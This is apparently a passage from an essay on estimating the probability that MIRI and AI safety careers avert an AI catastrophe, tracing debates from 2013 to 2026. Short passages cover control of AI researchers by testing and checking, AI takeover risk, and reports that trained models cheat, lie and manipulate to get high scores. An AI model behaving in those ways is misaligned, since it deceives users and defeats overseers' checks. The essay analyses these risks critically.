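The argument soon reached people outside this circle. In 2015 the Vox journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find out how to do the most good with their money and time. According to the excerpts in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021), people there told him that AI risk matters more than global poverty even if the chance of reducing it is minuscule, because 10⁵² future people could depend on it. Matthews objected that one could use this logic to defend just about anything.

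Matthews then asked what a $1,000 donation to MIRI would achieve. If it reduces the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, it saves 10³⁵ lives in expectation, but if it reduces the risk by only 10⁻⁶⁶, it saves far less than one. He had no confidence that anyone could tell these two reductions apart, and he thought the argument for donating required someone to do so.

The blogger Scott Alexander counted the zeroes in Matthews's two figures and put them at 10⁻¹⁷ and 10⁻⁶⁶. In *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), he replied that we can tell them apart, because no realistic event has a probability as low as 10⁻⁶⁶. To illustrate this, he imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI. In the same second, a tornado picks the researcher up (10⁻¹²), a meteorite hits him (10⁻¹⁶) and terrorists blow up the building he lands on (10⁻¹⁵). A newspaper then reports that a Trump–Sanders election (10⁻⁴) ended in a tie (10⁻²),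 and the researcher turns out to have won the lottery twice in a row (10⁻¹⁶). Multiplied together, these probabilities come to 10⁻⁶⁵, which is ten times Matthews's lower figure for the chance that a donation to MIRI works.

Alexander added that the chance of a giant asteroid hitting the Earth is also far above 10⁻⁶⁶, so anyone who avoids the argument about AI by lowering the probability still has to answer it for asteroids. He thought Matthews had started from a feeling that such charities don't work very well and then picked a number without checking whether it matched the feeling.

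He is right about 10⁻⁶⁶, but this doesn't show that 10⁻¹⁷ or anything higher is correct. The argument also leaves out the chance of doing harm. Yudkowsky and Balfour's mugger both argue that the chances of doing good and harm are very unlikely to cancel exactly, which seems true. But if we don't know which is larger, a future of 10⁵² people magnifies a possible loss as much as a possible gain.

Even Matthews's higher figure is extraordinarily low. If $1,000 reduces the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, spending a trillion dollars at the same rate would reduce it by one in a hundred million. Matthews gave no reason to think the work was that hopeless, as Ryan Carey pointed out in *A response to Matthews on AI risk* (2015). Matthews had doubted whether advanced AI is possible and whether it would be dangerous. But being very unsure about a claim is different from being very sure that it is false, and Carey thought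 that doubts like these put a probability nearer to 50% than to 10⁻¹⁵.

Carey also quoted Rob Wiblin's comparison with volunteering in a US presidential campaign. A volunteer has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of changing the result, and nobody calls volunteering a Pascal's mugging. The comparison shows that it can be reasonable to act on a small probability, but political scientists can estimate the volunteer's chance from past votes. For research on AI risk, Carey mostly argued that there are so many possible approaches that it would be hard to show that all of them had much lower odds.

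Matthews later changed his mind about AI, writing in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026) that he had obviously been wrong in 2015. By then he worked for the foundation Coefficient Giving, though the progress of AI since 2015 is reason enough for the change. That progress does not show what $1,000 given to MIRI in 2015 achieved.

### Is one per cent a safe minimum?

In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), Thorstad criticises the step from rejecting a probability like 10⁻⁶⁶ as too small to insisting that the probability must be at least 1%. If the future is large enough, even a 1% chance of saving it has enormous expected value. His main target is the time of perils hypothesis, but the criticism applies equally to the claim that an organisation must have at least a 1% chance of averting a catastrophe.

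Thorstad objects that people assign the 1% without offering new evidence. Anyone can invent further claims with enormous stakes. His example is a "time of carols", in which everybody in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He would give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Countless claims about the distant future are incompatible with each other, so most of them must have very low probabilities. He concludes that a strong claim starts with a negligible probability and needs an argument to raise it.

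The strong version of the time of perils hypothesis also combines several claims: existential risk is now 10–20% per century, it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and it will then stay low for perhaps a billion years. Thorstad thinks it is far from obvious that the combination deserves a probability anywhere near 1%.

He adds that repeating the move can make the combined probability very small. If somebody defends eight independent claims by giving each of them a 1% chance, the chance that they are all true is 10⁻¹⁶, which is below the 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ threshold under which the philosopher Bradley Monton would ignore a probability. But claims about the future often share hidden variables, so the combined probability could be much higher than the product of the individual probabilities.

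Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticises, replied that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had used the 1% figure to illustrate how expected value works: a hypothesis that is probably false can still matter if the stakes are high enough, so a critic has to show that its probability is negligible. He also objected that Thorstad was treating his own low priors as the default and demanding that everyone else argue against them. Another commenter said that the time of carols is absurdly specific, whereas people in most centuries will want to reduce extinction risk and may well succeed.

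Chappell is right about the logic, and the carols are a poor comparison. But Thorstad's demand for evidence is fair when someone uses the 1% to decide where to give money. Greaves and MacAskill suggest, in a passage Thorstad quotes, that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. This averages 10⁻¹¹ per $1,000, a million times Matthews's higher figure. But a 1 in 100,000 chance is still a thousand times lower than 1%, and few research organisations have had a billion dollars to spend.

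### Is this the most influential time in history?

MacAskill's argument uses a prior much like the leverage penalty, but he applies it to whole periods of history. He calls a time influential if resources spent directly on doing good at that time have a high expected benefit per unit. Whether the present is influential matters to donors because they could save their money and give it later. Money earning 5% a year would grow 17,000-fold in 200 years, so there is a case for waiting unless we have unusually good opportunities now.

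MacAskill's prior comes from the self-sampling assumption, under which we reason as if we were drawn at random from everyone who ever lives. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, our chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are, it is one in a hundred million. Raising that to 10% takes a likelihood ratio of more than ten million. MacAskill notes that a good randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05 gives a ratio of about 3, and he can't see why informal arguments about the future should count for three million times as much.

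His 2019 version illustrates the limit that error sets. Suppose that people at the most influential time would certainly have seen evidence of it. If people in just one of the past hundred centuries saw similar evidence, the likelihood ratio is at most 100. MacAskill thinks one century is a conservative count, given the founding of the major religions, the industrial revolution and the two world wars. A ratio of 100 raises his 2019 prior of 1 in 100,000 to only 1 in 1,000. He put his own posterior at between 0.1% and 1%, and called these numbers "very made-up".

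Ord replied that the conclusion depends mostly on the prior, which he thought was probably wrong. Some events, such as extinction, can happen only once, so if they happen early they can't happen later. He would start with a rule that if an event hasn't occurred in n periods, its chance in the next one is 1/(n + 2), or 1/(2n + 2) in the version he prefers. Homo sapiens has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives 1 in 2,002 or 1 in 4,002. But Ord would count lives instead of centuries. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the chance of a pivotal event in the next century becomes about 5% or 2.5%.

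MacAskill answered that Ord had changed the question from whether we are the most influential people to whether a pivotal event is coming. Ord's method also fails for questions like the first one. If exactly three people will ever live, the simpler version of the rule gives their chances of being the most influential as 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12. These add up to 3/4, but they should add up to 1 because one of the three must be the most influential. The result also depends on when we start counting, and is very different if we start with the first mammals rather than the industrial revolution.

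Ord accepted that the rule shouldn't be used for every superlative, such as being the strongest person ever, but he thought MacAskill's prior had a worse problem. If humanity died out next century, it would be no surprise if this century or the next were the most influential. A tiny prior for living at such a time therefore implies that extinction in the next century is almost impossible, and we can't learn that just by counting people.

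Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, argues that the problem is mathematical. MacAskill's claim assumes a long future, but people who think this century is decisive usually think so because humanity might not have one. If N is the number of present and future people, in millions, the prior chance of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/N, which can be vastly larger than 1 divided by the average of N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last. That possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000, which is 13 orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion.

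The choice of prior makes an enormous difference to the evidence required:

| Prior | Probability | Bits needed to reach 10% | Result if the likelihood ratio is at most 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, a trillion trillion people to come | 10⁻¹⁸ | 57 | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| MacAskill, a hundred trillion people to come | 10⁻⁸ | 23 | 0.0001% |
| MacAskill's 2019 version, for a century | 1 in 100,000 | 13 | 0.1% |
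| Mogensen, 10% chance that we are the last generation | 1 in 77,000 | 13 | 0.13% |
| Ord, for a pivotal event next century | 2.5% | 2 | 72% |

Ord's figure is for a less demanding claim than the others, because a pivotal event can happen without anyone being able to influence it. Mogensen's correction is harder to reject, because it uses MacAskill's own assumption. But it doesn't make the claim probable, since 13 bits is still about twice MacAskill's limit.

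MacAskill has another argument that doesn't depend on the prior. A well-educated European in 1600 who wanted to help the distant future believed in witches, had never heard of most of the risks we now worry about, and would have done better to pass their money on to us. Knowledge has grown ever since, so we should probably expect people after us to spend money better than we would. Mogensen objects that this argument implies we are more influential than everyone before us, which the self-sampling assumption also makes improbable. He also finds the line between spending and investing unclear, because MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investing but seems to count changing a society's values as spending.

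An organisation can avert a catastrophe even if it doesn't exist at the most influential time in history. If it has a 2% chance of averting one this century, that chance is the same even if people in 2300 turn out to have far better opportunities. Those later opportunities give a donor a reason to consider saving the money, but they will exist only if humanity survives until then.

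## The dispute over MIRI's "medium probability" of success

A donor who starts from a prior about vast influence still needs evidence about the particular organisation. Peter Hurford, who was comparing charities, asked for that evidence on LessWrong in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* (2013). Yudkowsky had often argued that MIRI had a "medium" probability of success. Nate Soares, who later ran MIRI, took this to mean something like 1% or 10%, rather than the odds of winning a lottery. Hurford wanted to know where the estimate came from and what would count as success. The long argument that followed was mainly between Yudkowsky and Carl Shulman, a MIRI research fellow who thought 10% was much too high.

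### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky defined success as building a Friendly AI. He thought that people who only lectured others about the problem would never confront its hardest parts. But he added that he wouldn't consider his life wasted if other people reused MIRI's work after it had closed, or if future historians concluded that MIRI had mattered. These outcomes are very different, and an organisation can matter to a success that would have happened without it, as with Salamon's 30% step.

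His main evidence was that almost nobody else was doing the work, and he argued that it's hard to add much in a field where many people already work. As far as he could see, only MIRI was studying problems such as how an AI could modify itself and still be sure of keeping its goals. He also thought that each step of the research probably depended on the one before, which made an early start valuable.

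The all-or-nothing model described earlier shows roughly how much this could matter. Suppose a solution costs somewhere between $1 million and $10 billion. If MIRI is the only group that ever works on it, spending $10 million gives it a 25% chance of success. If others spend $90 million before the deadline, MIRI's $10 million adds only 1.1 percentage points to the chance of success. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on others staying away until it is too late, and their absence in 2013 was only moderate evidence that they would.

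He also objected to the idea that a problem must be hard because it is important. He asked why people wouldn't expect workshops and paid researchers to make progress on this problem, as they would on an ordinary mathematical one. A commenter called Furcas replied that he did expect progress, but not success. He argued that MIRI was racing against researchers with the easier task of building any powerful AI, and that being 80% finished would be worthless if those researchers finished first. This seems right, because an ordinary open problem has no deadline.

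Yet Furcas also thought that if humanity did reach a good future, there was perhaps a 50% chance that MIRI would have been valuable. The two views are consistent. If a good future has a 2% chance, and MIRI makes the difference in half of the cases where it happens, then MIRI has a 1% chance of averting catastrophe.

Yudkowsky's other argument was about modesty. In *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*, a comment replying to critics of Salamon's talk, he called it "wrongheaded" to say that Friendly AI probably matters a great deal but that MIRI has only a tiny chance of helping to create it. He argued that if Friendly AI had a serious chance of saving the world, humanity should put a lot of effort into it, and anyone who saw that nobody was doing so should do more. That is a good reason to start work, but it doesn't show that a small group will succeed, because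 there may be important, solvable problems that no existing group can solve.

### The whole route and the single dollar

Yudkowsky refused to defend MIRI by multiplying a tiny probability by a vast payoff, so he needed its chances of success to be reasonably large. But no ordinary donation has a large chance of saving the world. He therefore distinguished the chance that a whole route to a good outcome works, such as building Friendly AI before anyone builds something dangerous, from how much one more dollar adds to that chance.

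Suppose a route costs $100 million and has a 5% chance of working. Each $1,000 then contributes, on average, a one-in-two-million chance of success. Yudkowsky saw nothing wrong with giving the $1,000, because the chance of success of any large all-or-nothing project can be divided this way. MIRI made the same point in 2015 by comparing donations to monthly savings for a child's education. A particular $100 will hardly change the child's prospects, but saving it is not like buying a lottery ticket. But Yudkowsky would not pursue a route whose total chance was one in two million just because the prize was enormous. He expected another route to be far more promising, and thought people should look for it or create it.

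He seems to have set the limit fairly high, since he refused odds of 1 in 2,000. In the comments on *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, he wrote that he usually ignored a one-off chance of 0.1% and would be uncomfortable building his life around even a 10% chance. Since he had built his life around Friendly AI, he presumably thought its chances were better than 10%.

The distinction explains how a small donation can be sensible, but it doesn't give a probability for MIRI, which is much larger than a single donated dollar but smaller than a whole route. The distinction also depends on how finely people divide the routes. Suppose a route with a 5% chance of success consists of 100 research ideas, only one of which can work, each with a chance of 1 in 2,000. The route would be worth pursuing under Yudkowsky's rule, but a researcher who spent a career on any one of the ideas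 would be working at odds that Yudkowsky rejected.

Shulman needed the distinction less because he was willing to multiply the probability of success by the value at stake. He pointed out that governments had spent over $100 million on asteroids for a far smaller reduction in risk. If a one in a million chance of averting a catastrophe is worth $100 million, a 10% chance is worth $10 trillion. An organisation could therefore be well worth funding with a chance far below 10%, just as most laboratories working on a malaria vaccine are worth funding although they won't invent one. He was glad that MIRI existed and thought it had reduced the risk, but by less than 10%.

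### Shulman's hidden variables

Shulman thought that all work on AI risk, taken together over time, had a small-to-medium chance of making an enormous difference. He gave several reasons why MIRI's own chance had to be far smaller:

- AI might be too far off for MIRI's work to matter.
- MIRI's approach might turn out to be irrelevant.
- MIRI was tiny compared with AI research as a whole, or with governments.
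- Other people might do the same work later.
- The work might speed up AI and so increase the risk.

How near AI is affects several of the others. If it arrives soon, nobody else has time to take up the problem, but MIRI has hardly any time to solve it. If it is a century away, MIRI might well finish, but so might many other people. Here are some invented figures, assuming that the danger is real:

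| AI arrives in | MIRI solves the problem in time | Nobody else would have | Averting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| 40 years | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| 100 years | 40% | 2% | 0.8% |

If the three dates are equally likely, the averting probability is 1.9%. Multiplying the average of the second column (17%) by the average of the third (44%) gives 7.5%, which is about four times too high. Yudkowsky stressed that MIRI had no competitors, and Furcas stressed that it had no time. Both are most likely to be right if AI comes soon. Shulman said he would be surprised if anyone could build AI with general, human-level abilities (AGI) within 20 years.

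The relevance of MIRI's approach also depends on how near AI is. MIRI hoped to work out a mathematical theory that would let it build a safe AI before anyone else built a dangerous one, so the theory had to be extremely useful for building AI as well as for making it safe. Shulman would have been surprised if the unusual problems MIRI worked on produced such large gains. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one speaker said the fastest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge of machine learning", which is very unlike a system designed for safety from the start. If so, the sooner AI arrived, the less likely it was to be the kind MIRI was preparing for.

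Shulman argued that the more likely MIRI was to succeed, the less its success would be needed, because AI systems could do the same work. If 10 to 50 people can build a safe AI within 50 years, then a few hundred AI systems that aren't much cleverer than people, but think 1,200 times as fast, should manage it in less than a month (50 years divided by 1,200 is about 15 days). People could keep these systems under control in the meantime by testing copies of them, limiting what they can do and checking their work.

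Wei Dai, another commenter, thought the hard part was philosophy, which people can't solve by gradually improving their controls. He expected AI systems of this kind to be better at making AI more powerful than at making it safe, and pointed out that anyone who wants 50 years of work in a month can't check much of it. Shulman answered that people could give the systems small tasks, such as finding a proof that a computer can check. He didn't claim the plan was free of risk, but his estimate only required it to work some of the time, since whenever it works, humanity could have managed without MIRI.

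The last item on the list affects the probability that MIRI causes an existential catastrophe. One commenter argued that MIRI's research on topics such as decision theory would bring AGI closer, that rivals could steal unpublished results, and that gathering dozens of brilliant people to build an AI would encourage competitors. Yudkowsky was unconvinced that the work could reasonably be expected to do net harm, and thought MIRI should mostly keep private any results that might speed up AI. The commenter answered that every AGI researcher is unconvinced about the dangers of their own work. If harmful and harmless researchers are equally confident, their confidence has a likelihood ratio of one and so is not evidence that their work is safe.

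Shulman also found it suspicious that Yudkowsky's opinions on the difficulty of the problem, the competence of other researchers and governments, and the productivity of a small team all made MIRI more important than other analysts thought it was. If the answers to five unrelated questions each have an even chance of favouring MIRI, all five will do so only one time in 32, whereas somebody biased towards MIRI might nearly always reach five favourable answers. The pattern could therefore be up to 32 times as likely with bias as without it, which is five bits of evidence, but the questions are related, so the true figure is smaller. Shulman admitted that he and the experts he relied on might themselves be biased towards sounding normal and respectable.

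### Base rates and "heroic epistemology"

Shulman wanted to start from the records of comparable people and then adjust for what is known about the individual. This method allows for extraordinary success. He had known Mark Zuckerberg before Facebook existed, and thought the evidence available then supported an expected fortune of over $100 million. For Apple's founders, he thought a similar method would have given a decent chance of building a fairly successful company and a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of building a gigantic one.

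The same method led him to doubt MIRI's plan. He could believe that a brilliant young scientist might do work worthy of a Nobel prize, but not that they would do it ten times, because nobody ever has. He thought the plan required a small group to make many major discoveries in a limited time. If the chances are independent, a team with a 50% chance of making each of five such discoveries has only about a 3% chance of making all five.

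Yudkowsky called his own approach "heroic epistemology". He asked whether there was a better way to attack the hardest part of the problem and whether a plan relied on someone else performing a miracle, rather than whether he belonged to a class of people who could plausibly save the world. He considered time spent worrying about one's class a "wasted motion", because it would have contributed nothing to the solution if the problem was ever solved. He also rejected any rule that would stop everyone from acting if their planet really was in danger.

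Yudkowsky cited his Harry Potter fan fiction as evidence that base rates mislead, since it had become hugely popular and helped MIRI recruit medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Shulman replied that this was one success among several attempts to reach such people, and that Yudkowsky's earlier projects included plenty of failures. Another commenter quoted Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast of a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 and a self-improving AI that transcends humanity in about 2020.

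Heroic epistemology is reasonable advice about what a researcher should think about during the working day, but a donor isn't doing the research and has other uses for the money. Shulman had just spent a month talking to donors in England who were considering groups that helped altruists choose careers, more research by Bostrom's institute, and a fund that would save the money until better opportunities appeared. Yudkowsky thought donors could compare how plausibly each option would lead to a good outcome without assigning any of them an absolute probability. This works for choosing between two charities that both try to reduce existential risk, but it doesn't support the claim that MIRI's probability of success is medium, because that is a claim about absolute probability.

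When people pressed Yudkowsky for the number, he said that he didn't know how to estimate such probabilities, and that the question forced him to look arrogant. He proposed to go ahead and let others debate the odds afterwards. Shulman remembered him saying that he needed to believe in success to work productively. Yudkowsky denied this and asked Salamon what she remembered. She wrote that he had never endorsed holding a false belief, but that she and some others had taken certain remarks as signs that he might be avoiding the subject. She had also been a bit afraid of disturbing his motivation. If colleagues hesitate to question a leader's estimate, their failure to object is weaker evidence that the estimate is right.

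### What would have changed Shulman's mind

Yudkowsky asked Shulman to name the easiest achievement that he thought MIRI couldn't manage and that would make him give up his approach. Shulman wouldn't give up statistics, but he named two results that would change his view of MIRI. The first was for MIRI to make two advances in AI that leading researchers, such as Google's Peter Norvig, considered as important as Judea Pearl's work on causal networks. The second was for a jury of AI experts to compare the output of MIRI's workshops with that of similarly qualified researchers, as far as possible without knowing who had produced which, and find MIRI many times more productive. In that case, Shulman would say that his model had been badly wrong.

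Yudkowsky replied that MIRI should keep advances of that size secret. He also argued that if Shulman's model made one such advance nearly impossible, a single one should be enough to change Shulman's mind. The arithmetic supports him. Suppose Shulman gives MIRI a 1% chance of being an exceptional group, and that exceptional groups make a major advance half the time while ordinary ones do so 1% of the time. One advance would then raise the 1% to 34%, and a second, independent one would raise it to 96%. But this is only the probability that MIRI is exceptional. Shulman pointed out that being as productive as Einstein or von Neumann would still not make MIRI likely to save the world.

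The jury was the more practical test, since the experts could have started with the results of a single workshop. Yudkowsky thought academics were terrible judges of anything not backed by overwhelming evidence, and he didn't expect to satisfy such a jury before the end of the world. Shulman had also offered, when he proposed the jury, to choose a test from whatever MIRI planned to attempt over the next one, three and five years, but he and Yudkowsky never agreed on a test in the thread.

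### From mathematics to an international treaty

In October 2016, when MIRI took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, Soares was comfortable saying that MIRI's odds of success were above 1%, though he didn't think they were "stellar". He thought humanity as a whole had a fairly low chance of success. By success he meant ensuring that the first AGI designs would be easy to align, that is, easy to give the goals their designers intend. His probability that MIRI would avert a catastrophe should have been lower, because somebody else might have achieved the same thing without MIRI, and a company could still build an alignable system carelessly.

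In 2015 Soares named five big open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. His colleague Scott Garrabrant soon developed logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Soares counted this as serious progress on two or perhaps three of the five.

As Furcas had feared, progress didn't turn into success. According to Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), Soares wrote in December 2020 that a more engineering-heavy research programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he saw no way out through hard work alone, and in April 2022 he announced a "Death With Dignity" strategy for MIRI. Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief executive, wrote in the update that little of the research done so far, including MIRI's, had dealt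 with the core of the problem.

MIRI then turned from research to persuasion because, according to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its staff had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop the development of the most advanced AI. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) stated the new aim as a worldwide shutdown of that development. Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan he knew of. Lisa Thiergart, also at MIRI, disagreed with the change. In a note to Bourgon's post, she argued that MIRI's advantage was still research, and that strong technical arguments aimed at government advisers and AI companies would achieve more than public campaigning.

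By the end of 2025, MIRI was doing only a small amount of technical alignment research and had spent about $7.1 million that year (MIRI 2025). Yudkowsky and Soares had published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their colleagues had drafted an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence. According to MIRI, several members of Congress had told its staff that the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. This is rather weak evidence, because politicians have reasons to be polite to authors, and MIRI itself said it remained to be seen how much would turn into action.

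MIRI continued in the same direction in autumn 2026, publishing a news service called AI StopWatch and a memo on China's willingness to cooperate. Soares had given up on the technical route, according to *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), an interview in the Brazilian magazine Exame. He wanted the United States and China to track advanced chips as they would material for nuclear weapons. In October, IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* reported that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 50%.

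### Shulman's factors in 2026

AI has turned out to be nearer than Shulman expected in 2013. Seven of his 20 years remain, but in the lecture series *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano expects AI to start automating AI research within a year or two. Christiano, an alignment researcher who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks this could soon lead to billions of AI agents that are better than the best people at almost everything. This equally supports Yudkowsky's view that an early start was urgent and Furcas's view that MIRI would run out of time. The first row of the table above is therefore the relevant one.

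The danger also looks greater than it did in 2013, when Shulman cited Christiano as someone who thought humanity was probably not doomed by AI. Christiano now thinks that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would carry about a 50% chance of an AI takeover. He hopes people will do better than that, so the two views don't flatly contradict each other, but he is clearly more worried than he was.

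The evidence has gone strongly against MIRI's approach. Companies built their systems by training large neural networks, much as the speaker in 2013 had predicted, and MIRI has largely abandoned its attempt to solve the problem first. A commenter on Bourgon's post objected that only 10 or 20 people had ever tried an original approach, too few to show that the problem is hopeless. That is a fair defence of the field, but it doesn't make MIRI's own research more likely to matter in time.

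Later developments only partly support Shulman's argument about AI systems doing the safety research. AI systems can now do the kind of task he suggested, since the introduction to Christiano's lectures describes mathematics as already automated. But Christiano also reports that current training methods produce models that increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get high scores, and that nobody has a dependable remedy. It is still uncertain whether we can trust these systems with safety research, which was one of Wei Dai's concerns.

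MIRI has remained small. Its December 2025 fundraiser aimed for $6 million, and MIRI reported raising $1.8 million plus $1.6 million in matching funds. Size probably matters less for its present plan, however, because a bestseller needs only two authors, far fewer people than it would take to build an AI before the large companies do.

MIRI has also become easier to replace. In 2015 it described itself as the only organisation specialising in long-term technical research on alignment. Since then, other groups such as Redwood Research have taken up technical safety work, and MIRI helped set up a shared office for some of them. Others are also doing MIRI's newer work. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that his non-profit, ControlAI, has shared a draft ban with members of Congress from both parties. In September 2026 a British MP introduced a bill to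 prohibit superintelligence, and two American politicians announced similar legislation.

Shulman correctly predicted that more people would take up the problem as AI came visibly closer. But if some of them joined because of MIRI, they are part of its influence as well as its possible replacements. Counting them only as replacements would underestimate the probability that MIRI averts a catastrophe, while crediting MIRI with everything they achieve would overestimate it.

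Whether MIRI sped up AI is the least settled of the five. Bourgon writes that its founders originally wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, and that MIRI turned to the alignment problem in about 2003. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives its original purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. The commenter in 2013 worried that MIRI's mathematics would help others build AI, but that research turned out to be mostly irrelevant to modern systems, so it probably didn't speed them up much either.

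MIRI may have done more to bring AI forward through its influence on people. Two of DeepMind's founders took part in the 2010 Singularity Summit, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but he was well placed to know about OpenAI. Even if he is right, other people might have founded similar companies a little later, perhaps with less interest in the danger. Even a short delay could matter a lot, though. If each extra year before AI arrives raised humanity's chances of avoiding catastrophe by one percentage point, bringing AI forward by two years would cancel out a 2% probability that MIRI averts one.

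MIRI's influence has therefore come mostly through people it persuaded, and much less through the technical results that Yudkowsky's 2013 case relied on. He had told Shulman that success never comes by the route people foresee, and that they find the unexpected route by continuing to work on the problem. The turn to policy fits this description, but any organisation that outlasts its first plan would be expected to adopt another. Estimating the new plan's chances requires new figures. If AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe without a ban, which is close to Soares's estimate, and an effective worldwide ban has a 10% chance whether or not the danger is real, then there is a 5% chance that a ban averts a catastrophe. For MIRI to have even a 1% chance of averting one this way, one in five successful bans would have to be ones that would have failed without it.

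## Estimates for one researcher or one team in a growing field

When Yudkowsky and Shulman argued in 2013, very few organisations besides MIRI worked on AI safety. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese (2025) counted about 1,100 people working full time on AI safety, up from 400 in 2022. Of the 1,100, 600 worked on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work. A new researcher or team now joins many others, so people have tried to estimate what a single member of the field contributes.

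The count is rough. McAleese guessed the size of each organisation from its website, LinkedIn and its publications. One reader noticed that his figures for past years had gone up between the two versions, and suggested that the current number could be 50–100% higher. Another count put OpenAI's safety staff at around 200, compared with McAleese's 25. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of a safety researcher.

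### Dividing the field's effect by its members

The simplest method is to guess how much the whole field reduces the risk and divide by the number of people in it. Taylor (2022), in *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, did this for several sets of opinions, from very sceptical to fairly confident. Taylor assumed only a 50% chance that AGI arrives within 50 years and, in scenarios where safety work could plausibly matter, a 10% chance that alignment researchers avert a disaster that would otherwise happen. Taylor found that, for the career not to look worthwhile, someone would have to be confident that the field will be well staffed, that its work is very unlikely to help, and that humanity will probably die out soon anyway.

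Much of the value comes from counting future people, so the career's chance of averting a catastrophe could be minute even though the estimate seems robust.

A set of Fermi estimates (rough sums with round numbers) that won a writing prize is a more extreme case. In the pessimistic version, 100,000 people work on existential risk for 10,000 years, at an average of 1,000 hours a year, and raise humanity's chance of lasting safety by one percentage point. If humanity never leaves Earth, 10¹⁶ lives are at stake. The estimate also allows a 99% chance that some flaw in our picture of the world makes all this effort irrelevant. The sum is then

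10¹⁶ × 1% × 1% / 10¹² hours = 1 life per hour

The moderate version gives 10³⁸ lives per hour. Only a factor of 100 of the increase over the pessimistic version comes from more effective work, which takes 1,000 years and reduces the risk by ten percentage points. Nearly all the rest comes from assuming a future with 10⁵² people. A career of 100,000 hours has a one in a billion chance of averting the catastrophe in the pessimistic version and a one in ten million chance in the moderate version, before the discount for a flawed picture of the world.

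*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a 2023 post, estimates only the probability and leaves out the size of the future. Its unit, the microdoom, is a one in a million chance of an existential catastrophe. The post assumes that AI risk is above 20% and that 350 people work on reducing it, and then tries three models.

In the first, the benefit grows with the logarithm of the field's size, and a field of 100,000 people would cut the risk by 20 percentage points. One more person averts

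20% × log(351 / 350) / log(100,000)

or 49 microdooms. This has the same form as the earlier formula for a problem of unknown difficulty. With McAleese's 1,100 people instead of 350, the result falls to 16.

The second model assumes that the 350 people already reduce the risk by ten percentage points, and that a tenth of them account for 90% of the effect. The average is 286 microdooms per person, but the median person averts only 31, and even someone at the 90th percentile averts 269. Taylor argued that a newcomer who knows nothing about their own ability should use the average. That is right for an expected value, but most newcomers have some idea whether they are likely to be among the best in the field. The third model assumes that growing the field from 350 people to 10,000 would cut the risk by ten percentage points, with everyone contributing equally, which gives ten microdooms each.

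In April 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania published a much lower estimate in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*. The student wanted a figure that sceptics would accept, so the main inputs were cautious:

- The risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.75%.
- Each doubling of research effort cuts that risk by 5% of its value.
- The career lasts 3.6 years, from graduation in 2029 until AGI makes it pointless, and junior researchers produce less than average. It therefore amounts to 1.7 full researcher-years out of the field's 15,000.
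- 30% of the work would not have happened otherwise.

The main result was that the career does as much good as giving $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities. The career's total value was $13.6 million, or 3,400 lives at $4,000 per life. The calculation counted 90 billion present and future people, so the implied probability is about 0.04 microdooms.

In May the student corrected the post, which had credited the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record. The group's actual figure from 2022 was 25%. Using 25% with everything else unchanged would raise the result 33-fold, to a little over one microdoom. The student now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. A reader of *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* thought that it still basically held up, since the correction only strengthens the case for the career. That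 is true of the career advice, but not of the probability estimate.

| Estimate | Assumed effect of the field | Microdooms per career |
|---|---|---|
| Lives per hour, pessimistic | 1 point from 10 million careers | 0.001 |
| Lives per hour, moderate | 10 points from 1 million careers | 0.1 |
| 2023, logarithmic | 20 points from 100,000 people | 49 |
| 2023, unequal talent | 10 points from 350 people | 286 on average, 31 in the middle |
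| 2023, linear | 10 points from 9,650 more people | 10 |
| 2026, as published | 5% of a 0.75% risk per doubling | 0.04 |
| 2026, with a 25% risk | 5% of a 25% risk per doubling | 1.3 |

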